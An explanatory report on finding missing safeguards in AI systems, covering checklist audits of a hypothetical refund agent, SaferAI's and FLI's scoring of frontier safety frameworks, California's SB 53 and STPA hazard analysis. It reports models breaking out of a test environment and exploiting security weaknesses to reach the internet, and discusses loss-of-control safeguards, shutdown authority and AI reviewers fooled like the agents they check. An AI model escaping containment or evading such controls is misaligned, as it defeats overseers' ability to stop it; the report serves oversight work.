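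The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also plans lists of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. By 20 October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered a general concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no list for agents. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. A presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the new term.)

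### Checking the refund agent

Suppose the auditor now draws on two of these lists. She takes items from AIUC-1 on tool calls (the actions an agent performs through other software) and on plans for when something goes wrong, as CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes them. She adds two items from the AI security list of HITRUST, a certification body, and marks every item with Johnson's colours.

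| Expected item | What the auditor finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of inputs | The e-mail filter stopped all 200 test messages | Green |
| Controls that stop unauthorised tool calls | The cap blocks any refund above $100 | Green |
| Outside experts test tool calls every three months | Staff believe a contractor did this but can't find a report | Blue |
| A plan for harmful outputs, with named owners and a way to put things right | No plan and no owner | Red |
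| Publication of a model card, a document describing the model | Applies only to companies that build models, and the retailer licenses its model | Crossed out |

The red mark identifies a real gap. The retailer has a complete log of the agent's decisions, but if the agent started paying the wrong people on a Saturday night, nobody would be responsible for noticing the problem, stopping the agent or contacting the customers. The auditor found this gap in a few minutes by asking a question that someone else had written. HITRUST's list also has an item on incident response, so she would probably have found the gap with either list.

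The agent has another problem, which neither list reveals. A bank can take several days to pay a refund into a customer's account. A customer who is owed $90 writes on Monday, sees no money by Wednesday, and writes again. The agent doesn't check whether it has already refunded the order, so it pays another $90 each time the customer writes. An impatient customer could collect $450 in two weeks without lying. The filter lets the messages through because they aren't malicious, the cap allows each payment because it is under $100, and the log records all five payments correctly.

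The auditor gave the item on unauthorised tool calls a green mark. The item also covers decisions beyond an agent's intended scope, so she could argue that it includes repeated refunds. But she would look for repeated refunds only if she already suspected them, so the list would hardly help her find them. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes the general problem that governance standards specify what an organisation should control, but not where it should check an approval threshold or how it should block an unsafe action. The retailer has the threshold on the list, but applies it to each payment when it should also apply one to each order. The auditor can find this gap only by working through how this particular agent handles orders, e-mails and payments.

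### How far to rely on a list

Critics object that lists lag behind the technology, and for AI agents they clearly have. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) matches AI risks to existing frameworks, and the frameworks it found for agents all emerged in 2025 and 2026. Drafters can make a list last longer by keeping its items general, but the auditor then has to supply the detail. For example, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) covers agents that connect to outside tools through a common protocol. Its recommendations include isolating the tool servers from other systems, which it places under Annex A's controls for AI resources and tooling. The safeguard fits that older list, but only an engineer who already knew that tool servers need isolating would think to put it there.

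The lag matters less when the missing safeguard is organisational. The Tempe investigators found Uber's organisational omissions using a standard written for aviation. The refund agent's missing incident plan is also an organisational omission. Companies that adopt a new technology often neglect safeguards that older industries have used for years, and old lists are good for finding those omissions.

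Box-ticking is a more serious objection, because a better list doesn't prevent it. A company that wants a certificate has a reason to produce whatever will satisfy each item, whether or not it reduces the risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also covers less than a customer might assume. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) explains that it shows an organisation's management system meets the requirements, but does not certify that any deployed system is safe or secure. The paper proposes keeping the conformity verdict and adding a separate technical diagnosis, so that a pass on conformity can't hide a technical failure.

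Even a company that acts in good faith can satisfy a checklist item with a weak safeguard. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build AI agents, found that many of the developers' controls were themselves AI systems, such as a second model that checks the first, and were open to the same failures as the agents. If the retailer asked a language model to approve each refund, an auditor could mark "independent review of payments" as present, although a message that fooled the agent might also fool the reviewer. Looking for evidence that a safeguard works, not only that it exists, reduces this problem but makes the audit slower and more expensive.

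The remaining objection is that lists record past accidents, and the people who write them largely agree. Philip Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, described it to Underwriters Laboratories as "a set of requirements and safety lessons learned", and Johnson's team built the 1973 version of MORT by collecting the best parts of safety programmes from around the world. Lists can still help because not every accident has a new cause. The causes of the Tempe crash included an inattentive operator, a disconnected safety device and a company that didn't check its own rules, none of which was new in 2018.

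Lists take little effort to use, and an auditor can repeat the comparison next year or give it to a colleague. Two auditors may still disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, as Knox and Eicher accept, but they will have asked the same questions. A list also helps prevent auditors, including experts, from forgetting a safeguard. These are good reasons to use a list in every audit, but not to use only a list, because a system can have every safeguard listed and still have a hazard like the repeated refunds.

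The auditor should therefore follow the order that ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes for companies, and use the list only after her own analysis. She can also improve the list. Knox and Eicher tell analysts to add a branch when they meet a situation that the tree doesn't cover. Similarly, once someone has discovered the repeated refunds, the auditor can add the question "Is there a limit on the total refunded for one order?", which can help the next retailer she visits before it loses any money.

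## Finding what frontier safety frameworks leave out

An auditor can check a document, as well as a system, against a list of expected safeguards. Outsiders who study the largest AI companies often have only documents to work with. The companies publish their frontier safety frameworks, so anyone can check them for omissions without asking for access. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish such frameworks, and twelve have done so.

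### What a complete framework would contain

Most frameworks commit the company to certain safeguards if a model becomes capable of something dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation group METR, lists other features they share, including a timetable for testing models, oversight from inside and outside the company, and a procedure for updating the policy.

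To see what the frameworks leave out, an outsider needs a description of a complete one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, took theirs from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, which have managed severe risks for decades. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Their ideal framework has four parts:

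- *Risk identification*: how the company finds out which severe harms its models could cause, including harms that nobody has thought of yet.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation*: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model is approaching that limit.
- *Risk treatment*: the safeguards themselves, which cover theft of the model, misuse by customers, and models that act against their developers' wishes.
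- *Risk governance*: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks that the company follows its own policy.

Risk analysis is the least familiar of these, so consider the refund agent as an example. The retailer might set its risk tolerance at a 1% chance per year of losing more than $50,000 to wrongful refunds. It would then choose a warning sign, such as the agent handling more than 1,000 refunds a day, and a standard the safeguards must meet once that happens, such as stopping 99% of improper refunds in tests. If the agent passes 1,000 refunds a day and the safeguards stop only 90%, the retailer switches the agent off until the safeguards improve. The retailer should also explain why stopping 99% of improper refunds would keep its losses within the tolerance.

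For an AI company, the warning sign is usually a capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The standard for the safeguards might be that they stop more than 99% of attempts to trick the model into helping. An outsider can check whether a company's framework leaves out any of the steps. For example, if a company publishes a capability threshold but no risk tolerance, nobody can say whether the threshold is too high.

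### How SaferAI scored twelve companies

Stelling and colleagues turned the four parts into 65 criteria, each with a checklist, and applied them to all twelve frameworks. For each of the resulting 780 scores, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see how they reached it.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it contains nothing on the subject and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. The other possible scores are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

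Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 50% on any of the four parts. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is relevant to the small company's third-place ranking.

A score of 18% means that a company's published policy falls far short of what an established high-risk industry would expect. It does not measure how safe the company is or what share of the feasible work it has done. The researchers call their criteria aspirational, and they expected low scores from an industry that has only recently begun to manage risk in this way.

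### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling" to test the possible objection that nobody could satisfy such a demanding list. This is the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the highest-scoring of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion, using the same weights as before.

Their two criteria for audit, which count equally, show how the calculation works:

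| | Internal audit | External audit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 57.5% |
| Peer ceiling | 50% | 90% | 70% |

Microsoft has the best commitment on internal audit and G42 has the best on external audit. A company that copied both would score 70% on audit, higher than any of the twelve companies. If it copied the best commitment on every criterion, it would score 47% for risk identification, 39% for risk analysis, 54% for risk treatment and 75% for governance. Each part counts for a quarter of the total, so the overall peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median score.

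Comparing scores with the ceilings can also help explain why something is missing. On governance, the median company scored 20% against a ceiling of 75%, so good commitments exist but most companies haven't adopted them. On risk analysis, the median was 17% and the ceiling only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for risk analysis may not exist yet.

The peer ceiling, which takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, probably makes improvement look somewhat easier than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five leading developers, which the researchers count as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to keep the promise. Choosing the highest score also favors scores that were too generous.

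Another weakness of comparing companies with their peers is that it can't reveal what they all lack. All twelve scored 0% for a commitment not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, so an auditor who used only the peer ceiling would have found no gap there. The list drawn from other industries reveals omissions that the whole AI industry shares, and the peer ceiling then shows which of them at least one company has begun to fix.

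### What nearly every framework lacks

The omission most relevant to this report is a process for finding unknown risks. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for looking for them before release, and the other three scored 10% or less. Most frameworks name two to four familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and describe how the company will watch for those. Most of the companies have no written procedure that would lead them to notice another severe hazard if a model created one. Meta did better on looking for new risks after release, because it describes workshops, threat-modelling exercises and a way of adding new areas of risk. But it sets a high threshold for starting that process, since a model must first be able to carry out an entire threat scenario.

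An earlier version of OpenAI's framework included such a process, a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk. It described the existing categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent in the later version, so OpenAI had considered this safeguard before leaving it out.

All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. xAI described the harm it wants to avoid as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures give the size of the harm but not its probability, and no company combined the two. A company that accepts a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster could therefore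 publish the same sentence as one that accepts a one-in-a-million chance.

The weakest safeguards were against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it. The median score was 6%, and OpenAI scored highest at 30%. OpenAI listed properties that would make a misaligned model safe, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but did not explain how it would measure them. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety without describing how. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". The companies may be answering honestly, since researchers have not solved the problem, but an outsider still can't judge what each company would do if a dangerous model arrived before the research was finished.

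Researchers know how to set up an internal audit, in which employees who don't manage the risks check the work of those who do. Seven companies did not mention one. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, by placing its framework under the company's ordinary internal audit, but it did not make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure. Eight companies scored 0% on whether they have an executive in charge of risk. Banks have long had both internal audits and risk executives, so technical uncertainty doesn't explain why these safeguards are missing.

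### Limits of the scores

Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies wrote, which is the first limitation they acknowledge. A careful company with a short framework may score worse than a careless one with a long framework. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results.

The study's scores also measure whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A company can earn marks for a capability threshold set so high that a dangerous model never crosses it, or for promising an outside audit and then hiring auditors who lack the expertise or independence to criticise it. In the terms used for the retailer's agent, the study's method can find an unspecified safeguard but not an evidence gap. Some scores also depended on judgement, since the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not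 sharp.

The 65 criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and three of its authors, including Campos, also worked on the scoring. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked an important safeguard when they wrote the proposal, all twelve companies could lack it and none of the 780 scores would show it.

The overall percentages are less informative than the individual scores. Finding unknown risks counts for a fifth of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total, so a company that wrote a perfect process for it would gain at most five percentage points. Fox and colleagues had the same problem with clinical notes, where an average over all the facts barely changed when a critical one was missing. A board can learn much more about what to fix from its company's 0% score on internal audit than from a total of 18%.

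### A second set of grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses a different method to grade companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. It has 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each area they were assigned, without fixed weights.

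Anthropic's framework received a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The other four companies, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Unlike SaferAI's study, the index also covers the companies' testing, research and whistleblowing policies. No company's overall grade across the six areas was higher than Anthropic's C+.

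If one omission matters much more than the rest, experts who choose their own weights can mark a company down heavily for it, which a fixed average can't do. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a company can't tell exactly how much each omission lowered its grade.

The two sets of results mostly agree. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, although SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind and the institute placed it below. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because, for the part on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, and did only the grading separately. Anything missing from SaferAI's list is therefore likely to be missing from the institute's too. The index still provides a partly independent check on SaferAI's judgement of what the companies wrote.

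Its reviewers found some of the same gaps in the newer frameworks, including few measurable thresholds and weak independent oversight. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger line. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), its report on the index, Axios concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

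### Comparing a framework with its earlier versions

A promise that a company has removed from its safety framework is one of the easiest omissions to find, because a program can compare the new version with the complete earlier one and list every deletion.

Stelling and colleagues made this comparison for the two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's second version named three internal councils with a role in governance, and the third replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The second version also gave a numerical example of a dangerous speed-up in AI research, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The third version set the threshold at a substantial acceleration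 from "historical rates" and gave no number.

These comparisons can't show whether a change was for the worse. A company might delete a threshold because it turned out to measure the wrong thing, or keep a practice but stop describing it in public. Stelling and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons. They judged that neither xAI nor Google DeepMind had clearly justified its changes. Anthropic did explain its changes at length when it released the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. That version removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

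SaferAI's study scored Anthropic's previous version, from May 2025, so the company's 34% applies to a policy it no longer uses. The current version could score higher or lower. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework credit for external reviews of its risk reports, but criticised the loss of the pause commitment. SaferAI had given Anthropic 50% on the criterion for halting development, which carries about 3% of the total weight. Cutting that score to zero would lower Anthropic's total by less than two percentage points, although the pause commitment was among the most important in the document.

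OpenAI published an additional framework in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. The institute reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. SaferAI's scores already reflect the 2025 revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind. According to the institute, SaferAI last updated its own ratings in July 2026, so readers who want a current score can find it there.

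### When the law requires an answer

When frameworks were voluntary, a company that left something out risked only a poor grade. California changed this with SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Developers must then follow their framework, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

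In the European Union, the AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. As Stelling and colleagues describe it, the duty is to supply the framework to the office, which helps the regulator more than the public. California, by contrast, requires companies to publish their frameworks.

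An auditor can use these laws to find two kinds of omission. If a company's framework doesn't cover a subject that the laws require, the auditor can compare the framework with the laws. If the company promises a particular document in its framework and that document doesn't appear, the auditor can compare what the company produced with what it promised.

A dispute over OpenAI concerns the second kind of omission. On 14 September 2026, Forlini (2026) reported an accusation by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI had committed to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it a tier from one to three for each: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier would require particular safeguards.

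OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards, which describe each model and its testing, contained no tiers and no sections for the four categories. The Midas Project counted at least three violations and drew particular attention to the missing loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

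OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It said its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, was the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and that the new framework explains how those existing practices correspond to legal requirements. OpenAI had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older policy, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level.

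This reply is stronger for cyberattacks than for loss of control. If a company publishes a serious assessment of a model's hacking abilities, a reader may not care much whether the result is called a tier or something else. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for loss of control. Stelling and colleagues did credit OpenAI with listing related dangers in that policy, such as models that copy themselves or undermine their own safeguards, but listing these dangers is not the same as assessing a particular model for them.

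Anyone can verify that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but whether OpenAI broke the law is unresolved. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, and public documents can't show whether it did. The answer may also depend on whether a company can fulfill a promise in one framework with work done under another. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

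The case also shows a weakness in a law that lets companies write their own rules. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune magazine that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." His group could identify the missing tiers only because OpenAI had named four categories and specified three tiers for each. If OpenAI had promised to "assess risks as appropriate", the Midas Project would have had nothing definite to look for. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a vague framework is safest. A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying the minimum a framework must contain, as the EU's code does.

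In August, three weeks before the accusation, OpenAI itself called on California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) connects this change of position to the July incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Detailed promises or room to adapt

The companies have a serious argument for keeping their frameworks flexible. They are writing rules for models that don't exist yet, and nobody knows which safeguards will work on them. A detailed rule could commit a company to a test that turns out to be useless. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has called for "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" testing. Stelling and colleagues also record the argument that rigid commitments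 can distort risk assessment. Employees who know that a particular finding would stop a product launch have a reason not to reach it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one, which would make the world no safer.

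If every company accepts this second argument, any company that weakens its safeguards lowers the standard for the rest. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a disaster possible, so it could stop applying to Meta's model if a rival's model made the same disaster possible.

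A joint pause would solve the problem in principle, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of pausing if competitors do too. The Future of Life Institute points out that the companies' proposals do not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the conditions for a pause have been met.

How much detail a framework needs also depends on its purpose. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between a framework that helps a company learn how to manage new risks and one that lets outsiders hold it to account. Vague language does little harm when the purpose is learning, because the company can revise its approach as it learns. But outsiders can't hold a company to account if nobody can check whether it has done what was "appropriate". They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to learning,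 even though lawmakers increasingly rely on them for accountability.

Independent checks could allow both. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to do this, with companies designing their own risk management and government bodies checking their claims. The report still treats the right level of detail as an open question for California. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed setting up an industry standards body to test models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. If competent outsiders can examine what a company does, its public framework needs less detail. However, most of the companies SaferAI scored had not firmly committed to letting outsiders do so.

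Technical uncertainty is a much better excuse for some omissions than for others. A company doesn't need to know how future models will behave before it appoints a risk officer, sets up an internal audit, promises not to interfere with outside evaluators or explains why it deleted a commitment. Even if its risk estimates are crude, it can also publish the probability of disaster it is willing to accept, because that is a decision about values. The case for flexibility is strongest on loss of control, where a precise safeguard written today might well be wrong. Even there, a company could commit to what it will do if a dangerous model arrives before the safeguards are ready.

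## Deriving the needed safeguards from the hazards

SaferAI's researchers took their criteria from older industries, and the refund agent's auditor took hers from published standards, but nothing on her lists led her to the repeated refunds. She can instead derive a list from the system itself. She starts with a harm she wants to prevent, works out how the system could cause it, and lists the safeguards needed to stop it. Any safeguard on that list that the system lacks is a missing one.

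### From HAZOP to STPA

Chemical engineers have derived safeguards from hazards since the 1960s, using a method called the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A small team goes through the design of a plant one section at a time. They state what should happen in each section, such as coolant flowing to a reactor, and combine it with a fixed set of guide words, including "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "no flow", they ask what could stop the coolant, what would happen next, and what would protect the plant. Because they apply "no" to every section, they have to consider an absence even where nobody expects one.

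Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, began developing System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in 2004 for systems in which software and people make many of the decisions. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes it as a replacement for HAZOP and similar methods when a system is complex. The analyst examines "control actions" instead of flows. A control action is any command that one part of the system, human or machine, gives to another. For each one, the analyst first asks what happens if nobody gives the command when the system needs it, a question that closely resembles the guide word "no".

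### The four stages

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) analyses a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The system pumps water into a pool of spent fuel if the main cooling fails. The example is simple enough to show all four stages.

1. *Losses and hazards.* The analyst lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, then the states of the system that could lead to them. Koivisto's loss was the melting of the fuel, and one hazard was the water boiling down to the top of it.
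2. *Control structure.* The analyst draws a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. Koivisto's diagram includes the shift supervisor, the field operator, the valves and the pump.
3. *Unsafe control actions.* The analyst asks four questions about every command. Could it cause a hazard if nobody gives it? If someone does give it? If it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? If it stops too soon or lasts too long? At Loviisa, one unsafe control action is that the field operator doesn't connect a water source when the backup system is needed.
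4. *Loss scenarios.* The analyst asks why that might happen. A valve might be stuck, or flooding or radiation might keep the operator out of the room. The analyst also asks why a correct command might fail. The operator might connect the water but leave air in the pipe, which would wreck the pump.

Each scenario suggests a safeguard that would prevent it. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, treats writing these safeguard requirements as a fifth stage.

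For the first stage, Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards, because omissions are harder to see in a longer list. They also turn each hazard into a "constraint", a condition that the system must satisfy. Some constraints forbid the hazard, such as a requirement that aircraft keep a minimum distance apart. Others specify the response if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if two aircraft get too close, the system must detect this and prevent a collision. An analyst who writes only prohibitions may never ask who would respond when one of them fails.

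### The refund agent, stage by stage

The auditor can now apply the same stages to the refund agent. She uses the retailer's figure of $50,000 as the largest loss the company is prepared to risk.

| Stage | Result for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Loss: the retailer loses money. Hazard: the agent is paying refunds that the retailer doesn't owe. Constraints: the agent must not do this, and if it does, someone must stop it before the loss reaches $50,000. |
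| Control structure | The agent tells a payment service to pay refunds. The filter can block an e-mail and the cap can block a payment. Support staff can read the log but can't stop refunds. One engineer can cut off the agent's access to the payment service, but only with a director's approval. |
| Unsafe control action | Nobody gives the command "stop all refunds" while the agent is paying refunds that the retailer doesn't owe. |
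| Loss scenario | The agent starts paying the wrong people at 8 p.m. on Saturday. A support worker soon notices, but neither the engineer nor the director works at weekends, so the payments continue until 9 a.m. on Monday. |

If the agent can pay 40 refunds an hour, each just under the $100 cap, the retailer could lose almost $4,000 an hour, or about $148,000 over those 37 hours. The loss would pass $50,000 after about 12 and a half hours, at around 8:30 on Sunday morning. The retailer therefore needs someone on duty every day with the authority and the means to stop all refunds quickly.

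Testing the filter, the cap or the log would not reveal this, because all three would work the same whether or not anyone could stop the agent on a Sunday.

The auditor finds the gap by taking each constraint from the first stage and looking for the person or device that enforces it. Nobody can enforce the constraint on stopping payments in time, so she adds the missing stop command to the diagram and asks the four questions about it. If she had drawn only the existing commands, she might also have missed the gap, because the diagram would not have included an adequate stop command.

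She already knew from the published lists that the retailer had no plan for harmful outputs. But the retailer could have satisfied that item by writing a plan that named the director, and the agent would still have kept paying until Monday. The analysis gives her a deadline and shows that the person in charge needs a working switch as well as a title.

The same questions also lead her to the repeated refunds. When she asks how giving the command "pay a refund" could cause a hazard, one answer is that the retailer has already refunded the order. In the fourth stage, she asks why the agent would pay again and finds that it receives no information about earlier refunds. The question about timing also leads her to the repeated refunds, because the bank's delay prompts the customer to write again. She derives two safeguards, a check of each order's refund history and a limit on the total refunded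 for one order.

She still had to think of the case where the retailer had already refunded the order. But "When would it be wrong to pay this refund?" is a much easier question than "What could go wrong?", and the method requires her to ask the same kind of question about every command.

Some safeguards can worsen other hazards. If the agent doesn't pay a refund that the retailer owes, a customer loses money, so customers need a way to appeal. If staff use the new stop command to halt all refunds and leave them off for a month, many customers lose money. The command therefore needs its own safeguard, such as a rule about who restarts the payments and when.

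### Applications to AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined how leading AI companies identify hazards. Some mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but none described a systematic method. He applied STPA to a published outline of a safety case and concluded that it can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. One such cause was that security staff might lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers resist, a gap much like the one at the retailer.

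Mylius's study shows that the method produces useful findings, but not how many more it produces than other methods would. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not apply another method for comparison. He acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He also cites *From Silos to Systems*, a 2024 paper in which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon used case studies to trace unsafe control actions to possible losses in AI systems with narrower purposes.

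In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted the first steps of STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In their example, the user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease. The agent moves a work meeting to make room and reveals the reason in its e-mail to the user's colleagues. The researchers listed everyone with a stake in the calendar, asked what each of them valued, and turned each value into a possible loss. They derived two requirements from these losses. The agent must not put private information in an e-mail without permission, and it must promptly tell everyone invited whenever it moves an event.

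Software can enforce the privacy rule by blocking an e-mail. The other rule is harder to enforce because the software has to detect that an e-mail was never sent. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose a "mustlist" of actions that have to follow other actions, alongside the usual list of forbidden ones. They checked the design with a program that searches a simplified model of the agent for any sequence of steps that breaks a rule. The program found private data leaking when there were no rules, and no violations once the rules were added. So far they have tested only the model, and have yet to build the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

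Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a larger system, an AI company whose own staff use a coding agent. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents and checked whether the published frameworks name someone to carry out each control action. The frameworks name nobody for four of these actions, including pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI. The documents also name someone who can expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it.

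Carlucci and colleagues don't claim the companies lack these people, who may exist without appearing in public documents. But an outsider can't verify that anyone has the authority, and a company could fix this by publishing a job title. The researchers also used STPA to examine the command to shut down a running agent. They found that the command could come too late even if everyone did their job, because the approval procedure was slow or a warning was waiting in a queue.

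Analysts have also begun to use language models for parts of this work. Mylius argues that STPA suits these models because it divides a large, open question into many small ones. This is consistent with what Fox and colleagues found when they broke up the search for omissions in clinical notes. Carlucci and colleagues had a model propose loss scenarios, and warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety-analysis tool. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the language model and reports emailed with unresolved errors.

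### How much the methods find

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson invented STPA, and studies by other researchers are less favourable.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. The methods were STPA, fault tree analysis, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst takes each component, asks how it could fail, and works out the consequences.

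| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA performed best but took the longest. The three shares in the first column add up to 100%, so it seems the researchers counted a requirement again each time another group reported it. That column therefore compares the lengths of the groups' lists, not what share of the important requirements each method found. The second column is more informative. The students using STPA covered 70% of the types anyone reported, so even they missed some types that students using another method found. Only one group used each method on each system, and most of the students had little experience, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

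Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared two of these methods on a car's collision-avoidance system. STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. Eight came only from FMEA, so STPA does not always find everything the older methods do. An analyst using either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of the 30.

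At Loviisa, Koivisto used STPA and found all 40 component failure modes and all four operator errors in the plant's existing risk model. STPA described the human errors in more detail, but Koivisto concluded that it offered "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". That judgement applies to a simple system that specialists had already studied with several methods. A new AI agent is unlikely to have been analysed as thoroughly, so STPA has more to add.

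Google's experience was more encouraging. According to Mylius, two engineers there worked part-time for five months on an STPA of one of the company's services. They found defects, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. One of the two authors who reported this result also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

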